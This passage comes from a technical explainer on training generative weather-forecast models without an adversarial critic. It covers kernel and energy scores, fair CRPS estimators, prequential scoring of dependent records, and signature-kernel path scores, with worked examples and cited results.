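the squared distance between the average features of forecasts and outcomes. In the rain example there are two features, one marking rain and the other marking a dry day. Their averages are (0.5, 0.5) for the forecasts and (0.7, 0.3) for the outcomes, and the squared distance is again 0.08. Gneiting and Raftery proved propriety for scores of this type, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, they are the only proper rules whose divergence is symmetric in forecast and truth.

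### A critic in closed form

The MMD is also a maximum over critics, as its name suggests:

MMD(P, Q) = max over c of E c(Y) − E c(X).

The Wasserstein distance is the maximum of the same expression over all 1-Lipschitz critics. For the MMD, the permitted critics are weighted sums of the features, c(u) = w·φ(u), where the list of weights w has length at most 1. The expression then equals w·(E φ(Y) − E φ(X)), which is largest when w points in the same direction as the difference in brackets. Up to a constant factor, the best critic is therefore

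c(u) = E k(u, Y) − E k(u, X).

Its value at a map u is the average similarity of u to real outcomes minus its average similarity to forecasts. In the rain example, this is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for rain and −0.2 for a dry day. The original GAN's critic has to be trained by gradient steps to output the corresponding values, 0.58 for rain and 0.38 for a dry day, and these change whenever the generator does.

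The gradient of the squared MMD with respect to the generator's weights is twice the gradient of −E c(X), with the best critic c held fixed. Each update is therefore equivalent to one against a critic that is already optimal for the current generator. Adversarial training can only approach this by updating the critic many times between generator steps. But choosing the kernel fixes the family of critics in advance, while a network could learn to respond to differences that the kernel gives little weight.

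Two groups independently used this in 2015 to remove the critic from GANs. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2015) kept the GAN's generator and trained it to minimise the MMD between 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images at a time. The method is called moment matching because the Gaussian kernel's features cover all powers of the pixel values, so a zero MMD means that all moments agree. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani, 2015) used almost the same method and described the MMD as replacing the critic.

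Their image results were inconclusive. Both papers fitted a smoothed density to generated handwritten digits and reported the average log density of held-out real digits, where higher is better. The original GAN had scored 225. Li and colleagues scored 147 when generating images directly and 282 when generating the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Dziugaite and colleagues scored 315 generating images directly, although their digits had many visible artefacts. They point out that the MMD is closely related to this kind of density estimate, so the comparison may favour it. Versions of the same method scored both below and above the GAN, which suggests that the measure, the tuning or both mattered more than the choice between a kernel and a critic.

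Dziugaite and colleagues also proved a bound for finite samples. With a bounded kernel and independent data, the trained generator's squared MMD from the true distribution approaches the lowest attainable value as the sample size grows, but more slowly for more complex generators. Weather records do not meet the independence assumption.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *MMD GAN* that moment matching networks still trailed GANs on large image collections and needed large batches. To address this, they learned the kernel adversarially, which brings back a second network and the biased gradients that come with it.

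### One outcome is enough

The last term of the divergence, E k(Y, Y′), requires two independent outcomes that followed the same past, which a weather record never contains. But this term does not depend on the generator, so its gradient is zero and training can leave it out. The remaining terms form the expected score, E S(P, Y). A single recorded outcome gives an unbiased estimate of this score, whereas a critic would need several outcomes to judge the spread of an ensemble.

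Bouchacourt, Kumar and Nowozin (2016), in *DISCO Nets*, applied the idea to a task with the same structure as forecasting. Their network takes a depth image of a hand, in which some fingers may be hidden, and random noise, and returns a possible position for each of 14 joints. Each of the 72,757 training images comes with only one recorded pose. For each image the program generates several poses and computes

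(average distance from the recorded pose) − γ × (average distance between generated poses).

With γ = ½, this is half the energy score described below. With γ = 0, varied outputs bring no benefit, so the best network produces the same output whatever the noise.

The score has to be computed separately for each past. If a program instead pooled the forecasts for a batch of days, pooled the outcomes, and minimised the MMD between the two collections, as moment matching networks do with images, a faulty generator could look correct. An example is the generator from the last section that ignores its noise and follows an irrelevant digit of today's map. Scoring each day separately exposes the fault, because the pair term shows that the generator's members for that day are identical.

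The square root used in the image method also does not carry over to forecasts scored against a single outcome. Li, Swersky and Zemel minimised the MMD rather than its square, because the square flattens out near zero and its gradients become small. This works when comparing two large collections, but with a single outcome, taking the root of the score generally makes it improper. The squared MMD between a rain forecast p and one outcome y is proportional to (p − y)², so its root is proportional to |p − y|, under which an overconfident forecast of certain rain beat an honest 70%.

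### The energy score, the CRPS and strict propriety

Setting k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖^β, with a power β between 0 and 2, turns the kernel score into the energy score:

S(P, y) = 2 E‖X − y‖^β − E‖X − X′‖^β.

For the pressure maps, ‖x − y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the 2,048 grid points. Gneiting and Raftery introduced this score, in work whose journal version appeared in 2007, to extend the CRPS to several variables at once. They use half of the expression above, as many later authors do. For a single number and β = 1, half of it is exactly the CRPS:

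CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

This expression equals the earlier definition, the Brier score integrated over all thresholds, but it can be computed from samples alone. The CRPS has the same units as the forecast variable. If all members coincide, the pair term is zero and the CRPS becomes the absolute error, so forecasters can use it to compare an ensemble with a single forecast.

The energy score's divergence is also a squared distance between average features, so it cannot be negative. The kernel ‖x‖^β + ‖y‖^β − ‖x − y‖^β is an inner product of features, and its first two terms cancel in the divergence. They are needed because −‖x − y‖^β alone is not an inner product of features, since it is zero when x = y, which would force every feature to be zero.

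A kernel score is strictly proper if no two different distributions have the same average features. The kernel (1 + xy)² fails this test. Its features are a constant, a multiple of x, and x², so it cannot separate a standard normal distribution from one that returns −1 or +1 with equal chance: both have mean 0 and variance 1. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two maps, the condition is easiest to check with characteristic functions. The characteristic function f_P(u) = E exp(iu·X) is the average of a wave with frequency u over the distribution P, and its values at all frequencies determine P. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, apart from a possible extra term for the mean, the divergence has the form

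d(P, Q) = ∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² μ(u) du

for some weighting μ. For the Gaussian kernel, μ falls off exponentially with the square of the frequency. For the energy score it is proportional to ‖u‖^−(n+β), where n is the number of values in the map. Both weights are positive at every frequency other than zero, where all characteristic functions equal 1, so the divergence vanishes only if the two distributions are the same. The energy score also requires E‖X‖^β to be finite, which any forecast within physical limits satisfies. The Gaussian kernel is bounded and needs no such condition.

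The energy score has no length scale to set, unlike the Gaussian kernel with its σ. Multiplying every value by c multiplies the score by c^β, so changing units from metres to kilometres does not change how forecasts rank. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, up to a constant factor, the energy scores are the only kernel scores with this property that also treat all positions and directions alike.

The power must stay below 2. Let the forecasts have mean m̄ and total variance v, summed over all grid points. At β = 2,

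E‖X − y‖² = ‖m̄ − y‖² + v  and  E‖X − X′‖² = 2v.

Doubling the first expression and subtracting the second gives

S(P, y) = 2‖m̄ − y‖² + 2v − 2v = 2‖m̄ − y‖².

The spread cancels completely. The score is still proper because any forecast with the correct mean minimises it, but a generator that always returns that mean scores as well as a perfect one.

At β = 1 the score depends on the spread, as the two-point example shows. The outcome is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the generator returns −s or +s with equal chance. For s up to 1, the average distance is 1 between forecast and outcome and s between two forecasts. The expected CRPS is therefore 1 − s/2, which falls from 1 for a collapsed generator (s = 0) to 0.5 for a correct one (s = 1). Above s = 1 it is s/2, which increases with s. Gradient descent therefore increases the spread whenever s is below 1.

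### An unbiased gradient from a few members

The kernel score is an expectation over the generator's forecast distribution, which changes with the generator's weights. Reparametrisation makes it possible to differentiate this expectation without the density of the forecasts, which a generator does not provide. It writes each forecast as X = h(z; past), where the noise z is drawn from a fixed normal distribution. The weights then appear only inside h, and the expectation is taken over z, whose distribution does not depend on them.

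With m members x₁, …, x_m generated from independent noise, an estimate of the kernel score is

Ŝ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(x_i, x_j) − (2/m) Σ k(x_i, y),

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different members. Each pair is an independent draw of (X, X′), so the expected value of Ŝ is exactly S(P, y) for any m from 2 upwards. Because the noise distribution does not depend on the weights, the order of averaging and differentiating can be swapped under mild conditions:

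gradient of E Ŝ = E (gradient of Ŝ).

The gradient computed from a few members is therefore right on average. More members make it less noisy but don't change its expected value. A learned critic lacks this advantage because its errors bias the gradient however many forecasts the generator supplies.

On the pressure maps, one round of training with the energy score runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of days from the record, as in the WGAN-GP round.
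2. For each day, draw m fresh noise vectors and generate m maps.
3. For each day, compute the average distance of the m maps from the real map y, double it, and subtract the average distance between two different generated maps.
4. Average these scores over the batch, differentiate with respect to the generator's weights, and adjust the weights to lower the average.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use ten members by default. One round then needs ten generator batches, compared with six generator batches and sixteen critic batches for one generator update in the WGAN-GP round described earlier. Ten maps have only 45 distinct pairs, and computing the distances between them takes little computation compared with running a network. The computation for the pair term grows with the square of m, but for a single variable, sorting the members first reduces the growth to roughly m log m. The program differentiates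 only once, and the loss function stays the same throughout training.

With β = 1, the gradient can be read as a set of forces on the members. The outcome pulls each member with strength 2/m, and every other member pushes it away with strength 2/(m(m − 1)), regardless of distance. The combined push from the m − 1 other members can therefore at most equal the pull of the outcome. When the generator is correct, the outcome is another draw from the same distribution as the members, so the pull and the pushes at any given position cancel on average. When the generator is too narrow, the members sit close together while many outcomes lie outside the group, and the net force spreads the members out.

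Training with the energy score also avoids the cycling seen in the adversarial example. The outcome there was always 0 and the generator always returned θ, so its energy score is 2|θ|. Gradient descent moves θ directly towards 0 and, with a fixed step size, then keeps it within one step of 0. A decreasing step size removes that remaining error. For a real network the loss is not convex in the weights, so training may still end in a poor local minimum, but no second network is trained against the generator.

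### Which other losses allow this

The argument works for any score that is an expectation over forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues state this condition for training without a critic. More precisely, the score must be the average of a function of the outcome and a fixed number of independent forecasts, and a program must be able to differentiate that function. Products of expectations also qualify, since E[a(X)] × E[b(X)] = E[a(X)b(X′)] when X and X′ are independent draws from the same distribution.

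The logarithmic score, −log p(y), does not meet the condition because the density p(y) is not the average of any ordinary function of the forecasts. One could approximate p(y) by the share of forecasts that fall in a small region around y, divided by the region's volume. But for maps of 2,048 numbers, practically no forecast would fall in a region small enough to be informative. Even for a single number, the estimated score would be biased, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. If the region has a true probability of ½ and there are two forecasts, both fall outside it a quarter of the time. The estimated share is then 0 and its negative logarithm is infinite. The expected value of the negative logarithm is therefore also infinite, while the correct value is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

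The Wasserstein distance fails for a different reason. For any scoring rule, the expected penalty S(P, Q) is an average over outcomes. Forecaster A's margin over forecaster B when outcomes 0 and 1 are equally likely must therefore be the average of its margins when each outcome is certain. Suppose A gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and B gives all its probability to 0. If the outcome is always 0, A is at a Wasserstein distance of ½ from the truth and B is at 0, so A loses by ½. If the outcome is always 1, A is at ½ and B is at 1, so A wins by ½. These margins average to zero, so under a scoring rule A and B would tie when both outcomes are equally likely. Under the Wasserstein distance, A wins by ½, because its forecast is exactly right and B's is at a distance of ½.

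Using the Wasserstein distance on one outcome at a time would be harmful. The Wasserstein distance between an ensemble and a single outcome is the members' average distance from that outcome, which is the CRPS without its pair term. Minimising this average places all members at the median of the possible outcomes, just as minimising their average squared error places them all at the mean.

The f-divergences behind the original GAN and its relatives offer no alternative. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule, and that rule is again the logarithmic score.

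### Counting the pairs correctly

The choice of which pairs to average over has a large effect when m is small. The pair term can average over the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different members, as above, or over all m² pairs, including each member paired with itself. The self-pairs have distance zero, so including them shrinks the estimated average distance between forecasts by a factor of (m − 1)/m, and training then pushes the members apart too weakly.

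A normal distribution shows by how much. Suppose that the outcome is standard normal, the generator produces normal forecasts with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and training uses the CRPS. The average distance between forecast and outcome is √(2/π) × √(1 + s²), and between two forecasts it is 2s/√π. Dividing by m² makes the expected loss

√(2/π) × √(1 + s²) − (1 − 1/m) s/√π.

Setting its derivative to zero gives s² = a²/(2 − a²), where a = 1 − 1/m. The correct value is s = 1.

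| Members m | Best s when dividing by m² | Best s when dividing by m(m − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1 |

With two members, minimising the m² version perfectly would produce forecasts with little more than a third of the correct spread, however much data was used. Using this version with two members is equivalent to setting γ to ¼ instead of ½ in the loss of Bouchacourt and colleagues, who averaged over different members only, as did Dziugaite and colleagues. Li, Swersky and Zemel included the self-pairs, but this made little difference because they generated 1,000 images at a time. With 1,000 members, the best s in the normal example would be 0.998.

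Dividing by m² is a sensible way to judge a finite ensemble as a finished product, because it gives the exact CRPS of a forecast that assigns probability 1/m to each of the m issued values. It is a mistake in training, which aims to improve the distribution that the members come from. Meteorologists call the version that divides by m(m − 1) the fair CRPS, because it does not penalise an ensemble for being small.

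### The flat region of the fair CRPS

With only two members, the fair CRPS is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

The fair CRPS of two members is the distance from the outcome to the interval between them. If the outcome lies inside the interval, its distances from the members add up to the distance between them, so the score is zero and stays flat as long as the interval contains the outcome. If the outcome lies outside, the score is its distance from the nearer member. For an outcome of 0, the members −1 and +1 have a score of zero, and so do −100 and +100.

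A generator can learn the right spread from such a score because the members are random and both often fall on the same side of the outcome. The gradient then acts only on the nearer member and pulls it towards the outcome. When forecasts are too narrow, most outcomes lie outside the pair, so this pull is mostly outward. When they are too wide, the outcome is usually near the middle of the forecast distribution, and pairs that land on one side of it are pulled inward. The two effects balance at the correct spread. For a correct generator, the two members and the outcome are three draws from one distribution, so the outcome for a given variable lies between the two members a third of the time. On those days, that variable contributes nothing to the gradient.

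For larger ensembles, the fair CRPS is the average of this two-member score over all pairs. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) points out that a flat direction remains in a special case. If every member but one equals the outcome exactly, each pair's interval touches the outcome, so the score is zero wherever the last member lies. Exact equality would be very rare at ordinary precision, but programs often train large networks with numbers of 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. These numbers hold only two or three significant digits, so nearby values can round to the same number.

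Lang and colleagues work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where they trained a global ensemble model. Their remedy is the "almost fair" CRPS, a weighted average that gives weight α to the fair version and 1 − α to the version with m². With ε = (1 − α)/m, it equals

[1/(2m(m − 1))] Σ (|x_i − y| + |x_j − y| − (1 − ε)|x_i − x_j|),

again summed over ordered pairs of different members. Compared with the fair version, each pair now adds a small penalty proportional to the gap between its members, so the stray member has a reason to come back. If it is at distance r from the outcome, the score is (1 − α)r/m² instead of zero. The form of the sum also matters for low-precision numbers. By the triangle inequality, no term in brackets can be negative, so the program never has to subtract one large total from another of nearly the same size.

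Lang and colleagues set α to 0.95 and train with four members on a coarse grid and two on a finer one, where each member takes more computation. The adjustment brings back a little of the bias. In the normal example, the best spread is 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four, instead of 1. The full m² version gives 0.38 and 0.63, so the remaining bias is small by comparison, and it shrinks as m grows.

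The flat region matters much less when the score treats a whole map as one object. With two members, the unbiased energy score at β = 1 is zero only if the outcome lies on the line segment between the two generated maps. This happens on a third of days for a single number, but almost never for maps of 2,048 values. A generator trained on the energy score of whole maps can therefore use the unbiased two-member estimator and still receive a gradient from nearly every day in the record.

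## Does training with a score still work when observations depend on one another?

Training on a score averages penalties over the days of one long record. The usual justification for such averages assumes independent data, but weather on consecutive days is dependent. A high-pressure system over Scandinavia on Monday, for example, is usually still there on Tuesday. Standard GAN objectives rely on the same assumption, since they compare two distributions through independent samples from each. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that earlier work on forecasting with GANs, including Bihlo's, kept this assumption and did not study theoretically how dependence affects the result.

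This gap in the theory is not evidence that GAN training fails on dependent observations. With a fixed critic, averages over pairs of past and outcome converge under much the same conditions as average scores do. But for training with scores, theorems also describe the forecasts that it should produce from dependent observations.

### The prequential score

Suppose that a generator forecasts l steps ahead from the latest k observations. The number k is the window and l is the lead time. On a record y₁, …, y_T, the prequential score adds up the scores of all the forecasts that the generator could have issued along the way:

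S_T = Σ S(P(· | y_{t−k+1}, …, y_t), y_{t+l}), summed over t from k to T − l.

The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the prequential approach in 1984. Its name combines "predictive" and "sequential". Each forecast uses only observations that were available when it was made. In the pressure example, k = 1 and l = 3, so the 10,227 daily maps from 1979 to 2006 give 10,224 terms.

Minimising S_T is the same training procedure as before, but S_T treats the whole record as a single outcome. For the logarithmic score with l = 1, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, because the density of the record is the product of the densities of successive observations, each given its past.

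Pacchiardi and colleagues prove that S_T inherits propriety from S for a certain class of processes. A process is k-Markovian with lag l if the distribution of each observation, given everything before it, depends only on the k observations that end l steps earlier:

p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁, …, y_{k+l−1}) × Π p(y_{t+l} | y_{t−k+1}, …, y_t).

With l = 1 this is an ordinary Markov process of order k. Let P* be the true distribution of the record after its first k + l − 1 observations, and let Y be a record drawn from it. If S is proper, then

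E S_T(P*, Y) ≤ E S_T(P, Y)

for every P in the class. If S is strictly proper, equality holds only for P = P*.

As before, a forecaster who gives the true distribution for every past has the lowest expected score averaged over pasts. This holds at every t, so the true distribution has the lowest expected total. If P reaches the same total, it must match the true distribution's expected score at every t. By strict propriety, each of P's forecast distributions then equals the true one, and by the product formula these determine the distribution of the whole record.

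The proof does not assume that days are independent. Suppose that rain follows 80% of wet days and 30% of dry days, so that 60% of all days are wet. A forecaster who says 0.8 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.18. A forecaster who ignores the past and always says 0.6 has a worse expected score of 0.24.

### What a longer lead leaves out

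For l = 3, the Markov condition requires that the maps from the past two days add nothing to a forecast of today's map once the map from three days ago is known. Real weather violates this. For processes that don't meet the condition, the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper, so different processes can tie for the lowest score.

In the rain example, the chance of rain two days after a wet day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, and two days after a dry day it is 0.45. Suppose that in a second climate rain follows only 40% of wet days but 90% of dry ones. Again 60% of days are wet, and the two-day chances are 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70 and 0.45. The prequential score with k = 1 and l = 2 is therefore the same for both climates, even though wet spells last in the first and wet and dry days tend to alternate in the second.

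A generator trained at a single lead time can therefore give correct probabilities for that lead time but no information about how one day's weather depends on the previous day's. It can forecast Thursday's pressure on Monday, but estimating the chance that a heatwave lasts all week requires that missing information.

### From one record to the best weights

Propriety concerns the expected score over all the records that the process could have produced, whereas training uses one. Let φ̂_T be the generator weights that minimise S_T on the actual record, and φ*_T the weights that minimise its expected value. The second theorem of Pacchiardi and colleagues is that, with probability one,

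d(φ̂_T, φ*_T) → 0 as T → ∞,

where d is a distance between sets of weights. The weights that minimise the expected score given the record's first few observations converge to the same place, so the initial weather stops mattering. The main assumptions are these:

- **Compactness.** The set of allowed weights is closed and bounded.
- **Uniqueness.** Only one set of weights minimises the expected score, and the minimum does not flatten out as the record grows.
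- **Asymptotic stationarity.** The distribution of a stretch of k + l observations, averaged over all its positions in the record, approaches a fixed distribution.
- **Mixing.** Events far apart in time become independent. One version takes the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)|, where B happens at least m steps after A. This value must fall faster than 1/m, or only a little faster than 1/√m if the score has enough finite moments.

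The score must also be continuous in the weights and the data, and must not take extreme values too often. Together, these conditions ensure that the average score on the record is close to its expected value for all weights at once. The weights with the best average score on the record then have nearly the best expected score, and because φ*_T is the only set of weights with the best expected score, they are close to φ*_T.

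Capping the size of the weights ensures compactness, and for the energy score it is enough that the weather variable and the forecasts stay within fixed limits. Uniqueness fails for any ordinary neural network, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the forecast distributions to converge even where the weights do not, but they leave the proof to future work.

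They also call the assumptions hard to verify. A fixed seasonal cycle is compatible with asymptotic stationarity because the average over many years still converges, but a climate that keeps warming is not. A trend would do little harm to a perfect generator, since the right forecast for a given past could stay the same from decade to decade. But a real generator is an approximation, and the best approximation depends on which pasts are common, so weights fitted to 1979–2006 suit the weather of those years. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the error after 28 years of data.

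### Expected loss given the history

The theorem assumes stationarity and mixing partly because it compares the trained weights with those that would do best on average over all possible records, including histories that never happened. A forecaster needs weights that do well after the observed history.

Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, illustrate the difference with an example from Skouras and Dawid. Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be independent standard normal numbers, and let the observations be Y_t = X₀ + X_t. The offset X₀ is drawn once and then affects every observation, so two observations have a correlation of ½ however far apart they are, and mixing fails. The forecast is a constant θ, with squared error as the loss. Averaged over all possible records, the expected loss is

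E(Y_t − θ)² = 2 + θ²,

which is smallest at θ = 0. The constant that minimises the loss on one record is the record's mean, which approaches X₀ instead. By the first theorem's standard this is a failure, but it is what a forecaster would want. Given the offset, the expected loss is (X₀ − θ)² + 1, which is smallest at θ = X₀. If X₀ = 1.5, forecasting 1.5 costs 1 per step and forecasting 0 costs 3.25.

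Sinha Roy and colleagues therefore replace the marginal expected loss with a conditional one. They compare the average along the record of ℓ_t(φ), the loss at time t with weights φ, with the average of E[ℓ_t(φ) | y₁, …, y_{t−1}]. A theorem by Skouras and Dawid shows that the largest gap between the two averages, over all allowed weights, tends to zero. The theorem requires compactness and limits on the size and roughness of the losses, but neither stationarity nor mixing. Whatever happened before time t, the difference between the loss and its expected value given the history has mean zero. These differences are therefore uncorrelated over time, even when the observations are strongly dependent, so they average out.

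For the weights themselves to converge, the average conditional loss must also approach a fixed function with a unique minimum. This requires some of the stability over time that the theorem seemed not to need. Under continued warming, the average conditional loss may never approach a fixed function. The record's score would still track the average conditional loss over the weather that occurred, but the best weights could keep changing. Sinha Roy and colleagues check the conditions on dependence for a stationary autoregressive process, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous five plus noise. They leave deep networks to future work.

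They use the theory to update a generator as new observations arrive. Instead of a single best set of weights, they keep a probability distribution over weights, the prequential posterior:

π(φ | y₁, …, y_T) ∝ π(φ) exp(−γ L_T(φ)).

Here π(φ) is a prior distribution, L_T is the prequential score and γ sets the weight given to the data. With the logarithmic score and γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Under further smoothness conditions, the posterior concentrates around the best weights and approaches a normal distribution whose variance typically shrinks like 1/T. *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (2024), by the same four authors, had already proposed such a posterior for learning from interaction with an environment.

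Sinha Roy and colleagues forecast the 500 hPa map over Europe one day ahead on an 8 by 16 grid, using the previous three days. They updated the posterior about once per year of data from 1979 to 1998 and tested it on 1999–2002. Calibration error and NRMSE fell steadily with more years, and R² rose. They also tested a generator with 4,442 weights on Lorenz 96, a small chaotic system that imitates features of the atmosphere. It was at first less accurate than an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method for updating forecasts with new data, but eventually overtook it. The filter had little room to improve because its equations left out the system's fast variables. The posterior samples are approximate because the sampling algorithm, which the theorems do not strictly cover, skips a correction step to save computation.

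### Scoring whole paths

None of this restores the information that a single lead leaves out, so training has to score several successive steps together. The simplest way is to treat the next few maps as one long list of values and compute its energy score, which is strictly proper for the joint distribution. This would separate the two rain climates, because two given days in a row are both wet with probability 0.48 in one and 0.24 in the other. But the energy score ignores the order of the days, because rearranging them in the same way in every forecast and in the outcome leaves all the distances between them unchanged.

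The signature kernel is a similarity measure for paths that does depend on order. Join successive observations with straight lines to form a path X(s) in as many dimensions as there are variables. The path's signature is an infinite list of integrals. The first-order terms are the total change in each variable, and the second-order terms are

S^{ij} = ∫ (X^i(s) − X^i(start)) dX^j(s).

Suppose pressure rises by one unit over London and then by one unit over Paris. With London as variable 1 and Paris as variable 2, S¹² = 1 and S²¹ = 0. If pressure rises over Paris first, the two values swap, although the total changes are the same. Higher-order terms record more complicated sequences.

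The signature kernel of two paths is the inner product of their signatures. Up to second order, the London-first path has an inner product of 4.5 with itself and 3.5 with the Paris-first path. Solving a partial differential equation gives the full inner product without computing the infinite list of signature terms. Zacharia Issa and colleagues used the resulting kernel score in 2023 to train random differential equations without a critic.

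Dodson and Dutta (2025), in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, apply the signature kernel score to weather forecasting. A signature alone does not change if the whole path shifts up or down or runs at a different speed. They start every path at zero to capture shifts and add time as an extra variable to capture speed. They also pass each map through a Gaussian kernel before taking the signature. They prove that, with these additions and with weather variables confined to a bounded range, the score is strictly proper for paths.

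Their generator forecasts the 500 hPa map on the 32 by 64 grid from the previous ten observations. To produce a path, the program feeds each forecast back in as the newest observation. They trained on 2010–2015, used 2016–2017 for validation and tested on 2018. They used three ensemble members in training and 200 in evaluation, and computed the training score on 24 overlapping patches of 16 by 16 points. They trained a separate model for each path length, choosing among nine learning rates. The last column of the table is the CRPS divided by the standard deviation of the observations.

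| Path length (steps) | Calibration error | NRMSE | R² | Normalised CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.144 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.165 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.189 | 0.182 | −0.02 | 0.59 |

Dodson and Dutta conclude that the model beats climatology, the historical distribution of the weather, for paths of up to fifteen steps. But they take climatology's normalised CRPS to be about 1, which is too lenient. If the observations are roughly normal, always forecasting their long-run distribution gives a normalised CRPS of 1/√π ≈ 0.56. By that standard the model is clearly better at 2 and 5 steps, about equal at 10 and slightly worse at 15, which agrees with the R² column. A seasonal climatology would be even harder to beat.

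All four measures also treat each variable at each time separately, so they do not test whether the model learned how successive maps depend on one another. The study did not train the same network on another score for comparison, so it shows that training on whole paths is feasible, but not that the signature kernel improves them. The way the noise was drawn may also have affected calibration. Dodson and Dutta use the same noise draws for every starting time, and if these stay fixed throughout training, the gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected gradient under fresh noise.

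Numerical instability was Dodson and Dutta's largest practical problem. Terms of order n in the signature are products of n changes, so they grow very fast with the number of variables. Without the Gaussian kernel, a straight path on which all 2,048 values change by one standard deviation has a similarity with itself of about 10³⁸, close to the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Dodson and Dutta divide the data by the square root of the number of grid points, which reduces this similarity to about 2.3. They found this scaling by experiment, and earlier guidance had been tested on at most eight variables. Even with the scaling, only the Gaussian version was stable enough for training.

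A stable score can still give weak gradients. In a simulation of spreading fire, the signature score rose steeply when forecasts spread the fire too fast but levelled off when they spread it too slowly. Dodson and Dutta warn that such plateaus could slow training, since the gradient there gives little indication of how to adjust a generator that starts on one.

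## What do energy and kernel scores miss, and can that be repaired without a critic?

Strict propriety does not determine how steeply a score rises as the forecast moves away from the true distribution. If a faulty forecast scores only slightly worse than a perfect one, training removes the fault slowly, and a generator that cannot get everything right may never remove it. The kernel determines how much each fault worsens the score.

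### Choosing a kernel and its bandwidth

A generator that starts far from the data will learn from the energy score but hardly at all from a kernel score with a narrow Gaussian kernel. The difference shows in a generator that returns the same map whatever the noise, at distance r from the outcome. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, its score is 1 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²). The slope of this score, with distance measured in bandwidths, is 2(r/σ) exp(−r²/2σ²), which is 1.2 at one bandwidth and 0.00004 at five. The energy score with power 1 is 2r for the same generator, so its slope is the same at every distance.

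Widening the kernel restores the slope but weakens the score's response to spread. When σ is much larger than the distances involved,

exp(−r²/2σ²) ≈ 1 − r²/2σ² + r⁴/8σ⁴.

The r² term by itself gives the energy score with power 2, in which the spread of the forecasts cancels out. Only the much smaller r⁴ term responds to spread. For example, if the outcome is a single standard normal number and σ is 10, a forecast whose mean is off by 0.2 scores 0.0004 worse than the true distribution, and a forecast whose variance is 20% too large scores 0.000003 worse, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Under the energy score, these differences are 0.023 and 0.0024, a ratio of about 9 to 1. A generator trained with too wide a kernel can therefore have accurate means but badly calibrated spreads.

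The usual rule of thumb sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of observations. This can be too wide for forecasting, because maps from different years differ by the full range of the climate, while good forecasts for one day may lie much closer together. A forecast spread one-tenth of the climate's would reproduce the example above. Pacchiardi and colleagues set the bandwidth using data from the held-out years. Another option is to sum kernels with several bandwidths, which adds almost no computation.

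The bandwidth is harder to choose in high dimensions. Two maps of 2,048 independent standard normal values are about 64 apart, and the distance varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. A bandwidth of 6 makes every similarity almost zero. The median rule gives a bandwidth of 64, and nearly all similarities then fall between 0.59 and 0.63. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is almost linear in r², so it again measures little besides the mean. Distances between real pressure maps vary more, because neighbouring values move together, but the same problems tend to arise.

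Distances between raw values also ignore what the values depict. Suppose a forecast that leaves out a small storm is at distance 1 from the observation. A forecast that includes the storm but misplaces it by more than its width is at distance √2, because it is wrong in two places. This distance is the same whether the storm is 300 or 3,000 kilometres off. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the poor discrimination that fixed kernels can show on raw data to this kind of mismatch, especially for images, where single pixel values mean little.

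### How little the energy score depends on correlation

The energy score needs no bandwidth, but it responds weakly to errors in the dependence between grid points. To see how weakly, suppose the outcome Y is multivariate normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 at each of d grid points and correlation matrix Σ. Suppose the forecast X has the same distribution except that its correlation matrix is C.

The energy score's divergence is 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖. The three differences are normal with covariance matrices C + Σ, 2C and 2Σ, and all three have the same total variance, 2d. For a difference with covariance matrix A, the squared length has mean 2d and variance 2‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A (the squared Frobenius norm). When the length varies little from draw to draw, expanding the square root gives

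expected length ≈ √(2d) − ‖A‖² / (4(2d)^(3/2)).

The terms √(2d) cancel in the divergence, so correlations enter only through the small correction. Collecting the corrections leaves ‖C − Σ‖²/(2(2d)^(3/2)). The true distribution's own expected score is about √(2d), and dividing by it gives the relative loss:

relative loss ≈ ‖C − Σ‖² / (8d²).

Now suppose the d points lie along a line, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between points two steps apart, and so on. A forecast that treats all points as independent would produce speckle where the real outcomes are smooth, but with d = 2,048 its relative loss is only about 0.05%. A forecast with the right correlations but a spread 10% too small everywhere has a relative loss of 0.26%, about five times as much, although few people would notice its error on a map.

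The loss from ignoring local correlation falls as 1/d, because the number of strongly correlated pairs grows like d and the formula divides by d². If instead every pair of points on the map has the same modest correlation ρ, the relative loss is about ρ²/8 regardless of the number of points. The energy score is therefore worse at detecting errors in fine texture than in patterns that cover the whole map.

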